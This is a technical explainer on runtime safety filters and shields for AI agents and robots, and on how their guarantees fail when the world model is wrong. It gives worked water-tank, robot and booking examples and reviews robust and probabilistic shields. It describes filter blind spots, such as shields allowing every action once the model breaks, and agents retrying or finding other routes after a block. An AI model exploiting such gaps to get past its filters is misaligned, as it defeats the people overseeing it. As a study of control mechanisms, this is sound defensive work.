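# Runtime action filters for AI agents and their dependence on a correct world model

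## What a runtime action filter does and what it must know

A runtime action filter is a component that checks each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect. It can allow the action, block it, or replace it with another. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a neural network that steers a robot or a language model that can run programs and send email. Engineers use these filters when they cannot verify the agent itself, because it is too complex to analyse or is still learning. The filter can be much simpler than the agent, and so easier to check. Control engineers use the terms "safety filter" and "run time assurance", computer scientists say "shield", and builders of language-model agents mostly say "guardrail".

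### The loop

The basic cycle comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle in which the agent chooses an action at each time step, the environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, a number whose long-run total it learns to maximise. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A filter adds one step to this cycle. The agent observes and proposes an action, the filter decides, the environment changes, and the agent observes the result. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines the filter as a function that takes the current state and the agent's desired action as inputs and outputs the action that goes through. This function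 does not depend on how the agent works internally, so the same filter can work with a human pilot or a neural network.

A mobile robot that drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop. Ten times a second, its policy proposes to keep going. At 0.85 metres from the wall, another tenth of a second of driving would leave 0.75 metres, which is enough room to stop, so the filter allows it. At 0.55 metres, it would leave only 0.45 metres, which is too little, so the filter blocks the action and applies the brakes. The robot stops about five centimetres short of the wall.

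Suppose a customer asks a travel company's assistant, a language model, to cancel a hotel booking. To do this, the model has to issue a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program, query a service or change data. Here the call is a cancel command with a booking number. The filter receives the call before the booking system does. It looks up the booking, finds that it belongs to this customer and that cancellation is free until six in the evening, and lets the call through. After six, it would block the call and return a message telling the assistant to check with the customer first. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, standardises how agents find and invoke tools, but *AIRGuard* (2026) says it also turns tool descriptions and outputs into places to attack.

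### Three families of filter

A shield is a filter that an algorithm computes from a formal safety specification and a model of the environment. The specification can be as simple as a rule that a water tank must never run below one litre. The model is usually an abstraction, a simplified version with finitely many states that should allow every behaviour the real environment can show. For each state, the algorithm works out which actions leave the agent a way to stay safe from then on. Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices.

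Control barrier functions are used in robotics, where positions, speeds and motor forces vary continuously. Such a function assigns each state a number that is non-negative inside a safe set. The filter limits how fast this number may fall, which restricts the control inputs, and picks the permitted input closest to the one the agent proposed. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, contrast this with filters that do nothing until the system reaches the edge of the safe set and then take over completely. Those filters interfere least in principle, but they can make a machine jerk back and forth when the agent keeps steering towards the edge.

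Tool-call filters for language-model agents check tool calls by fixed rules or by a model's judgement. The filter in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reads each planned step's tool name, arguments, required permissions, estimated cost, type of side effect, and whether that effect can be undone. *AgentWall* (2026) intercepts and checks file operations and shell commands just before they execute on the host computer. A sandbox, by contrast, is an execution environment that limits which files, networks and processes an agent's actions can reach. *AgentTrust* (2026), which is partly promoting its own tool-call filter, calls sandboxes too low-level. The criticism has some merit, because a sandbox that permits traffic to the booking system cannot tell a wanted cancellation from an unwanted one.

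The idea is older than these agents. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and terminating it when it is about to break a rule. His example forbids the program to send messages once it has read a file. *More Enforceable Security Policies* extended the analysis to monitors that can also insert or suppress actions. In control engineering, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, described a way to introduce new control software while the system is running, with a simple, trusted controller in reserve behind a complex one. They demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex flight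 software should stay within the range that a second controller, based on the 747's long-proven control laws, can stabilise. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced shields in *Shield Synthesis*, building them for hardware circuits, which cannot halt or wait for a monitor's output. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the method to learned policies in work that appeared in 2017 and 2018. Filters for language-model agents followed, including NeMo Guardrails, LlamaFirewall and GuardAgent, and many more have appeared in 2026.

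### When a filter works

A filter is sound if no action it allows leads to a violation, provided its assumptions hold. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Bloem and colleagues use the example of a crossing between a highway and a farm road, where the two lights must never both be green and must both be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A filter that keeps both lights red forever satisfies these rules. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the similar example of a robot that avoids every collision by never moving, and expect that some customers would return it. Designers therefore also ask for minimal interference, which means the filter should block an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation.

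The fallback action is what the system executes in place of a blocked one, such as braking for the robot. The safety argument depends on it. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, the filter allows an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe from the state the action leads to. If the fallback can keep the system safe at the start, it can therefore still do so after every allowed action. As Wang and colleagues state, this argument requires the system to start in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. If the robot is already ten centimetres from the wall at full speed when someone switches the filter on, the filter cannot guarantee safety.

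In software, the usual fallback is to do nothing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that doing nothing never adds a violation if the policy only forbids things. The proof covers only external effects, not delay, retries or what the agent does next. For example, blocking a room cancellation breaks no rule about what the assistant may do, but the customer has to pay for the room if the six o'clock deadline passes in the meantime.

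Filters that rely on imperfect information make two kinds of mistake. A miss lets an unsafe action through, and a false block stops a safe one. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter shows how false blocks can lead to misses. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers had nevertheless ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". One pilot had told researchers that a single unnecessary automatic pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave it unable to prevent any collisions. For lift doors, avoiding misses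 matters more than avoiding false blocks, because a door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by only a few seconds.

### The world model and how it goes wrong

A runtime filter checks an action by predicting where it leads. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken a rule against collisions, but the driver can no longer prevent one. A useful filter has to step in much earlier, so it needs the car's position, speed and braking power, and it must count hitting the wall as bad. A filter's world model is everything it assumes about the current state, the effects of actions, and which states or actions are unsafe. Designers accept this burden, Sha explains, because in physical control it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but it is enough to tell whether the backup can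 still handle the resulting state. The filter can therefore work without evaluating the agent's reasoning, provided its prediction of the world is right.

Even Schneider's monitor, which checks only the steps taken so far, has a small world model. It relies on every way of reading a file showing up as a step it classifies as a file read.

Hsu and colleagues treat sensing, dynamics and the set of failures as separate parts of the problem, and a filter can be wrong about any of them independently.

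A state error is a mistake about current conditions. If the robot's range sensor reads 20 centimetres too far, the filter brakes at a reading of 0.55 metres when the true distance is 0.35 metres, and the robot hits the wall at a little over half a metre per second. In the booking example, the filter may hold an hour-old copy of the record, while the customer has since switched to a cheaper rate with no refund. The copy still shows free cancellation, so the filter allows the call. State errors can also make the fallback dangerous. The F-16 designers had to make sure that a failed navigation unit would not cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground.

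Dynamics errors are mistakes about what an action does. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver half their usual force, the robot needs a full metre to stop. A filter that has the distance right but still starts braking at 0.55 metres will let the robot hit the wall at about two-thirds of a metre per second. In the booking example, the filter may treat the cancel command as ending one hotel stay when it cancels the whole trip, including flights. A standard partial remedy in robotics is to prove safety for every "disturbance" up to some bound, though the bound is itself an assumption about the world. Hsu and colleagues include wind, motor wear and modelling error in the disturbance. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor for uncertainty to the backup-controller design, so that it can handle a class of physical failures as well as software faults.

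Finally, a filter can be wrong about what counts as unsafe, which is a specification error. If the robot's specification lists contact with walls but omits the stairwell beside them, the robot can drive down the stairs even though every measurement and prediction is correct. The travel company's rule permits any free cancellation on the customer's account, so the filter would also let the agent cancel a colleague's room booked on that account. Some rules are easier to specify correctly than others. Ray's running example is an assistant with access to email and payments. Its filter can enforce a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient by adding up recorded transfers. A ban on sending personal information to strangers is harder to enforce because the filter must identify personal information, which in practice requires a classifier that is sometimes wrong.

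All three errors can produce false blocks as well as misses. For example, a sensor that underestimates distances leaves the robot stuck in the middle of the floor.

The parts of a world model also become available at different times. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a care robot told to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock. The software can check the plan against house policy before the robot sets off. It needs current data to detect that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, and it can check whether the robot is moving safely along the corridor only while the robot moves. They conclude that no single filter can certify all three, and that safe deployment needs three separately certified layers. They allow that one component could contain all three stages, so the dispute is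 partly about what counts as one filter. Either way, a filter that checks an action once, when the agent proposes it, has to rely on stored or predicted facts for everything that can still change.

A safety guarantee names the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen. Hsu and colleagues make this point in reply to the complaint that such guarantees promise "absolute safety". Hobbs and colleagues state that once the real system deviates significantly from the model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. The filter may then still catch most unsafe actions, or it may fail exactly where the agent is most likely to go, and we cannot tell which from the loss of the guarantee alone. The answer probably differs between a slow sensor, a worn brake and a missing rule.

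The other open question is how the filter affects the agent. Hsu and colleagues describe a perfect filter as one that lets the agent pursue its task without any regard for safety, since no command it issues can cause a failure. An engineer may want exactly that, but an agent trained behind such a filter never experiences failure and may never learn to avoid it. Filter dependence means that an agent is safe or successful only while its filter is active. How likely this is should depend on when the filter is introduced, and Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, distinguish shields that are active during training from shields that engineers attach to a finished policy. Even a finished agent can respond to a block by trying again, looking for another route, or asking for permission. Ray shows that once blocks change what an agent proposes next, error rates measured on the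 unfiltered agent need not predict how agent and filter will behave together.

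## How a shield is computed, and what it does outside its model

The algorithm that computes a shield takes a world model as input, so the designer has to write that model down in full. One can then see exactly what the shield's guarantee covers, and what happens when the environment does something the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues set out the construction for learning agents, and current tools still follow its outline.

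### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

The first input is a safety specification, a rule whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "The tank never overflows" qualifies because an overflow happens at a definite moment, but "the drone eventually arrives" does not, because a drone still in the air may yet arrive. Standard methods translate the rule, written as a logical formula, into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation and one action per step and changes state accordingly. The automaton stores as much of the past as is needed to check the rule. If a valve must stay open for three seconds after opening, for example, the automaton counts the seconds since the valve last moved. When a step breaks the rule, the automaton enters an error state.

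The second input, the abstraction, is also an automaton. It too reads the agent's actions, but it reads a label, such as "between 40 and 41 litres", instead of the environment's full state. It must allow everything the real environment can do, so no real sequence of labels and actions may drive it into its own error state. It can safely allow more than that, such as a water level that falls faster than it does in practice. It contains no rewards or probabilities. The shields of Anand and colleagues, which enforce a wider class of rules, likewise need only the graph of possible transitions.

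The algorithm then combines the two automata into a game in which the system picks the actions and the environment picks the labels. Each position in the game pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction. The system loses if the specification fails while the abstraction still holds. The game treats the environment as an opponent because a strategy that beats an opponent also works against any other behavior the abstraction allows.

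The winning region is the set of positions from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, describes how to find it by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the unsafe positions. It then adds every position where, whichever available action the system takes, the environment can respond by moving into the unsafe set. It repeats this step until no more positions can be added, and the remaining positions form the winning region. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, and the review says current methods handle environments with billions of states.

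Finally, for each position in the winning region, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game inside the region. At least one such action always exists, so the agent always has an allowed move. If the starting position is outside the winning region, no shield exists for that rule and model, and the designer has to relax the rule.

What Alshiekh and colleagues call a preemptive shield is placed before the agent and needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of safe actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. Their post-posed shield is placed after the agent and works with any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer,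 2026) presents a tool that computes both kinds of shield and lets the user choose what replaces an unsafe action, such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action with the highest expected reward. A wrong model affects both kinds alike because both use the same winning region to determine which actions to allow.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and not at all while it is closed. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

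The specification automaton needs six states: valve open for one second, for two, or for three or more, and the same for closed. The abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre of water level. It omits the heater because the rule doesn't depend on energy use. Combining the automaton and the abstraction gives 600 positions. Two more, one for a failed specification and one for a failed abstraction, bring the total to 602.

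At the low end, suppose the tank holds just over 1 litre and the valve has to stay closed for one more second. The level may drop below 1 litre, which counts as running dry, so the position is lost. A tank at 2 litres with two seconds of forced closure left is lost too. At 3 litres, with the valve open and free to move, closing it would lead into these lost positions, but leaving it open would not. The position is therefore winning, and the shield removes only "close" from the list of allowed actions. The shield blocks closing even if nobody ends up drawing water in the next three seconds, because the model allows for somebody doing so.

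The same reasoning gives the upper limit. A tank can reach 100 litres if it is at 98 and its valve must stay open for another second, or if it is at 96 with two seconds to go. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to 96 with two seconds to go, so the shield forbids it. Opening it at 93 can lead at most to 95, 97 and then 99 litres, so 93 is the limit. The logical formula only requires a level below 100, but the specification automaton treats everything above 99 as unsafe, so the agent loses up to a litre of the range the formula allows.

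A coarser model makes the shield more restrictive. Suppose the abstraction recorded the level only in bands of ten litres. In this model, a tank in the sixties could be in the seventies after one second, the eighties after two and the nineties after three, but a tank in the seventies could be over 100 litres after three. The shield would therefore have to forbid opening from 70 litres upwards. It would still be sound, but it would block many harmless actions.

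Designers accept some of this coarseness because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features in the model. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, try to avoid it by computing the shield while the agent runs, and only for the decisions it could face next. If a service robot takes several seconds to drive down a corridor, the algorithm has that long to work out which turns at the end of the corridor are safe.

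### What the proofs establish

The shield is provably correct because the game starts in the winning region and every allowed action keeps it there. In that region, the specification can fail only if the abstraction has failed. The tank, for example, cannot overflow unless the water first behaves in a way the model rules out.

The proof shows that the sequence of labels and actions obeys the rule. It assumes that the labels are true, so it guarantees nothing about the water itself if they are wrong. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that a shield can keep a robot out of states marked "collision", but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle.

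Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference. For any action that the shield blocks, they construct a second environment that agrees with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and in which every continuation the abstraction allows has positive probability. The shield blocks an action only if the opponent could then force a violation in finitely many steps. Taking the action in the second environment would therefore lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent did afterwards. So any shield that has to work in every environment covered by the abstraction must block the action.

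Despite this result, the shield may interfere more than necessary in the real tank. If the real pump never delivers more than 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 litres is harmless, since the level cannot pass 99 in three seconds, but the shield still blocks it. This is a false block in practice, even though the shield meets the proof's definition of minimal interference.

### A pump that is stronger than the model

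Suppose the pump delivers 3 litres a second, but the model's maximum is still 2. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, as the shield allows, and nobody draws any water. After three seconds, the tank would hold 102 litres. The correct limit for this pump is 90, since 90 + 3 × 3 = 99.

Whether the shield can detect the mismatch in time depends on its labels. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues describe must use one-litre bands, as their diagram of the abstraction does, because it could not apply a limit of 93 litres without distinguishing 93 from 50. The text of their paper lists only three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99. A shield that read only these would get the same label at 93, 96 and 99 litres, so it would not detect the mismatch until the overflow.

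With one-litre bands, the mismatch shows after one second, when the level is 96 litres and the model allows at most 95. At this rate, the tank would take more than another second to fill. Smaller errors take longer to appear. If the pump delivers 2.5 litres a second, the level after one second is 95.5 litres, which falls in a band that the model allows. The mismatch then shows only at 98 litres, less than a second before the tank is full. The error also stays hidden, but does no harm, while somebody draws a litre a second, because the level then rises by 2 litres a second, as the model permits.

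A faulty gauge is worse than the stronger pump. The table compares the stronger pump's dynamics error with the state error that arises when the pump behaves as the model describes but the gauge reads 2 litres too low.

| Seconds after opening | Highest level in the model | Level with the stronger pump | True level with the faulty gauge | Reading of the faulty gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 93 | 95 | 93 |
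| 1 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 95 |
| 2 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| 3 | 99 | 102 | 101 | 99 |

With the faulty gauge, the tank overflows even though every reading fits the model. The sequence of labels satisfies the rule throughout, so the correctness proof still holds. No shield that relies on this gauge alone can detect the problem. A specification error would also go undetected. If the tank really held 98 litres, the shield would let the water rise to 99 without any reading contradicting its model.

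### Outside the model, the game counts as won

With the stronger pump, the abstraction enters its error state after one second. Alshiekh and colleagues define a position in the game as safe if the specification still holds or if the abstraction has failed, and this definition determines what the shield does next. They merge all positions where the abstraction has failed into a single "paradise state", from which the system always wins.

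Every action taken in the paradise state counts as winning, so the shield allows every action. At 96 litres, the agent may close the valve, which saves the tank but breaks the three-second rule, or leave it open and flood the room. After a single unexpected reading, the shield never filters again, even if the pump returns to normal, because the game never leaves the paradise state.

Leaving the model does not count as a loss, because if it did, the environment player could always win by picking a label that is impossible under the model, such as a jump from 50 litres to 100. No strategy could prevent that, so no shield would ever exist. Alshiekh and colleagues write that the system only needs to work correctly in environments that conform to the abstraction.

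The definition also means that the shield allows any action for which the model lists no outcome, because taking that action always leads to the paradise state. One might instead expect a shield to block whatever its model does not describe. Suppose the tank also has a drain, and the designer forgot to enter what opening it does. The shield would then let the agent open the drain at any time, even when the tank is almost empty. A complete abstraction rules this out, but incomplete models are common in practice.

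The problem is older than shields for learning agents. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) discusses programs derived automatically from a specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". It compares such a program to a football coach who promises to win provided that none of his players gets injured. The coach can keep his promise by injuring a player himself. Another example is a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 aircraft arriving at once. When one too many arrives, the system may stop serving aircraft altogether without violating its specification. Bloem and Ehlers therefore knew the risk when they later worked on the shield construction with its paradise state.

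Bloem and colleagues want a system to keep its guarantees as far as possible after an assumption fails, and they review several ways to achieve this. One method produces controllers that tolerate up to a fixed number of violated assumptions, provided that long enough periods without violations separate them. Another adds recovery steps for when the system can still meet its guarantees once the environment behaves normally again. They argue that each approach falls short in at least one respect.

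When the tank holds 96 litres, the stronger pump is running and nobody is drawing water, no action satisfies both rules. The valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank will overflow before then. Most people would accept wear on the valve to prevent a flood, but the specification doesn't rank the two rules, so the designer would have to add a ranking.

More recent shields behave differently. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says designers need to define a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region. In Pranger and Könighofer's tool, the preemptive shield falls back to the actions with the lowest risk according to the model. It maps each new observation to a state of the model and looks up the risks there, so it keeps filtering after a surprise, which is an improvement on the paradise state. However, the published formulas use only the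 current state and do not check whether the model allowed the step that led to it, so the shield cannot use the surprise as evidence that its model is wrong.

This fallback can also make things worse. Suppose the tank's two rules count equally. According to the model, closing the valve at 96 litres certainly breaks a rule, while leaving it open causes an overflow only if the inflow stays close to its maximum. The fallback therefore keeps the valve open, and the stronger pump floods the room. The older shield would have let the agent close the valve.

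The published experiments provide little evidence about how often such failures happen, because their models are correct. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shields for their two grid worlds from abstractions they call "precise". In the video game *Seaquest*, they took the shield's inputs directly from the simulator, so there were no sensor errors either. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the environment and the model from the same description. In one of their tests, agents crossed slippery tiles beside lava. The shielded agents fell in only a few times during training, while the unshielded agent kept falling in. This is good evidence that shields work with a correct model. To learn how they fail with a wrong one, someone would have to change how slippery the tiles are after computing the shield.

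### Small errors in probabilistic models

The worst-case game treats rare and common events alike. This can leave no safe action, for example if a sensor could fail at every step. Probabilistic shields therefore use a model that assigns each transition a probability. For each action, the algorithm computes the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks the action if this risk exceeds a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues set the threshold relative to the risk of the safest available action.

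The threshold does not limit the risk of the whole run. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must stay below 10%, which allows the agent to take a certain risky action once. The shield permits the action at every step because the agent could always act safely from then on, so an agent that takes it every time breaks the limit with the shield's approval. A meaningful certificate must therefore cover the agent and the shield together.

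Suppose such a certificate puts the probability of a violation within 100 steps at 1%, but the probabilities in the model behind it are slightly off. The usual measure of this error is total variation, the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states. If a brake fails once in 1,000 uses in the model but twice in 1,000 in reality, the total variation is 0.001. Let η be the largest total variation over all states and actions, and T the number of steps.

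One can bound the effect by replacing the model with reality one step at a time. At first, the model generates all T steps. Then reality generates the first step and the model the rest, then reality generates the first two, and so on. Each replacement changes how a single step is generated, which moves at most η of the probability from some of the states that could follow to others. Since each state's chance of leading to a violation is between 0 and 1, this changes the average chance of a violation by at most η. After T replacements, reality generates the whole run, and the probability of a violation has changed by at most Tη.

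With 100 steps and an error of 0.001, the bound is 0.1. The certified risk of 1% may really be as high as 11%.

A slightly better bound follows because each step's error can only affect the probability on which the model and reality still agree. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the model's distribution over states and the real one, and show that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − η of it. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the corresponding result for sequences of labels. The probability of any event within T steps changes by at most 1 − (1 − η)^T, which is never more than Tη. In the example, this lowers the bound on the risk from 11% to 10.5%. The difference is larger for long runs or bad models. With an error of 0.02 per step over 100 steps, Tη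 equals 2, which doesn't limit a probability at all, while the better bound gives 87%.

Even the better bound is often far too pessimistic. It assumes that every error makes a violation more likely, and that the agent encounters the largest error at every step. But a delivery robot's model may be badly wrong about a lift that the robot never uses, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Bian and Abate tested their bound on a simple weather model with 1,000 humidity bands, using it to estimate the probability of two rainy days in a row within the next three. They report a guaranteed error of at most 0.003, while the actual error was about 0.0004.

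When the model groups many real states together, the error η also has to be small between any two states in a group, not only between neighbours, because small differences can add up along a chain. Bian and Abate construct a chain in which neighbouring states are as similar as one likes, yet an event two steps away is certain from one end and impossible from the other.

The physical size of an error is a poor guide to η. With the stronger pump, the level after one second is 96 litres, but the model allows at most 95. The modelled pump rate is off by only one litre a second, but the model gave the actual outcome a probability of zero, so the total variation is 1 and the bound is useless from the first step. Tη is useful when a model is slightly wrong about how often things happen, but not when it has the wrong pump.

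Bian and Abate also show when a system reaches the better bound exactly. In their example, a bad state is unreachable in the model, but the real system has a small probability of entering it at every step. If this probability is 0.001, the chance of a violation is 9.5% within 100 steps and 63% within 1,000, and it approaches 100% as the run continues.

For a worst-case shield, a single missing transition of this kind voids the guarantee. The model contains no probabilities, so there is no η for calculating the remaining protection. Wrong estimates of how often something happens don't weaken the shield, as long as its model includes everything that can happen. An engineer who is unsure of the pump's flow rate can therefore widen the model's range to 3 litres a second before computing the shield. This restores the guarantee for the stronger pump, but the agent may then open the valve only up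 to 90 litres, even if the pump never delivers more than 2 litres a second.

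## Shields that allow for an uncertain or changing model

An engineer who widens the pump's range to 3 litres a second is guessing that 3 is enough. Guessing is harder for probabilistic shields, because few people know how often a given brake fails. Engineers can estimate the failure rate from trials, but a limited number of trials leaves some uncertainty, and the estimate goes out of date as the brake wears. Some newer shields therefore treat the probabilities as uncertain from the start, and others revise or test their model while they run.

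### Intervals instead of probabilities

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) first run each action N times from each state in a simulator and count how often each next state follows. They turn each count into a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range that contains the true transition probability with confidence of at least 1 − τ.

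If an outcome never occurs in N trials, the interval runs from 0 to 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N). If a brake works in all 1,000 trials and τ is 0.05, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/1,000), or 0.37%. A brake with this failure rate has about a 31% chance (1 − 0.9963^100) of failing at least once in 100 uses. A shield built on the plain frequency would use a failure rate of zero and let the robot rely on the brake indefinitely.

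The robust shield handles the intervals by modeling a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary picks the transition probabilities from within the intervals. This adversary is weaker than the opponent in the water tank game because it can set the brake's failure rate to 0.37% but can't choose when the brake fails. For each state s, the algorithm computes β(s), an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the agent acts as safely as possible and the adversary as harmfully as possible.

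The agent starts with a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation that the designer tolerates over the whole run. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget v(s′) to every state s′ that could come next. That budget must be at least β(s′), and it is 1 if the rule is already broken in s′. When the current budget is y, the shield allows action a in state s only if

max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y,

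where P(s, a) contains every probability distribution μ that fits the intervals. In words, the average of the next budgets, worked out with the worst probabilities the data permit, may not exceed the current budget. If the agent chooses its action at random, the condition applies to the average over its choices.

Suppose the budget is 1%, a brake failure would break the rule, and the robot could stop for good without risk after any successful use of the brake. For the first use, the condition is 0.0037 × 1 + 0.9963 × v ≤ 0.01, so v, the budget left after a successful use, is at most 0.63%. After the second use, 0.27% remains. A third use could carry a risk of 0.37%, so the shield blocks it. Shields with a fixed threshold per action do not track the remaining budget in this way.

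The table shows how the number of failure-free trials affects the result, with τ = 0.05 throughout.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate per use | Risk over 100 uses | Uses allowed on a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | almost 100% | 0 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 97.5% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 31% | 2 |
| 20,000 | 0.018% | 1.8% | 54 |

The brake may be excellent in all four rows, but the shield is cautious when it has little data because it cannot distinguish an excellent brake from a mediocre one.

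This gets worse in a realistic model, which has many transitions, because τ applies to only one. If the model has ψ transitions, all the intervals are correct with a probability of at least 1 − ψτ. Being 95% sure that 1,000 intervals are all correct requires a τ of 0.00005. The upper end of the interval after 1,000 failure-free trials then rises from 0.37% to 1.05%, so a robot with a 1% budget is not allowed to use the brake even once.

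Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits keeps the violation probability within the budget, whatever the adversary picks. They also prove the converse, that the shield permits every safe policy, provided β is exact and the abstraction doesn't merge histories with different consequences. An earlier shield for interval models, which gradually extended a list of allowed actions for each state, was sound but blocked more than it needed to.

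The experiments used a media-streaming task, a grid world called Color Bomb and the game Pacman, each in two variants, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. They compared the robust shields with a shield that had the exact probabilities and one that used the observed frequencies as point estimates. The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed its required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met their required level wherever the algorithm could build them. In a slippery version of Pacman, it couldn't build one from the smallest samples because no policy was safe enough for every probability within the intervals. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of the shield that had the exact probabilities.

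These experiments are good evidence that point estimates are risky. They are weaker evidence about whether the robust shields stayed within their exact limits, since each evaluation used 15 episodes. By the interval formula above, 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 22%, so the case for the exact limit depends on the proof.

The proof still assumes several facts about the world. The abstraction must be sound, so real states grouped together must have the same available actions and the same probabilities of leading to each group. The samples must also come from the environment in which the agent will work. The method uses a simulator because it has to sample every action in every state, including dangerous ones. If the simulator's brakes are better than the robot's, running 20,000 trials only narrows the shield's estimate around the wrong value.

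Finally, no number of trials can prove that something never happens. The designer must therefore know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. Suppose this minimum is 1% and every trial of an action leads to the same state. At τ = 0.05, 368 trials are then enough to rule out a second outcome. If the minimum is 0.1%, it takes about 3,700. A valve that jams once in 10,000 uses would violate both assumed minimums.

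### Unreliable and late observations

The intervals above describe the effects of actions, but the shield still has to know the current state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) covers the opposite case. Scarbro and Mangal assume that the model of the dynamics is exact, but that a neural network that interprets camera images sometimes gets the state wrong. From labelled images, they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for how often each true state produces each output of the network. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model in which the agent has to infer the state from such outputs.

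The shield keeps track of a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Because the error rates are given as intervals, many beliefs fit the same observations, and the shield maintains an envelope that contains all of them. It allows an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief in the envelope.

They give an example with two states, where an action is safe only in the first. Before the next observation, the probability of the first state is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then produces an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. In the worst case, the updated probability of the first state is 0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4), or about 54%. In the best case, it is 87%. The shield requires at least 60% even in the worst case, so it blocks the action. A shield that used the middle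 of each range would calculate 73% and allow it.

The resulting guarantee weakens quickly over time. If each allowed action is safe with probability at least 0.95, and safe actions never leave the safe set, the agent stays safe for 20 steps with probability at least 0.95^20, or about 36%. This bound holds only if the intervals contain the true error rates.

Scarbro and Mangal ran 200 simulated episodes per setting. They counted an episode as failed if the agent reached an unsafe state and as stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table compares the envelope with a single belief based on point estimates, each at the threshold that gave the fewest failures. In TaxiNet, an aircraft has to follow a runway's centre line. Obstacle is a grid in which 50 states produce only three different observations.

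| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | Single belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle | Envelope | 6% | 80% | 14% |

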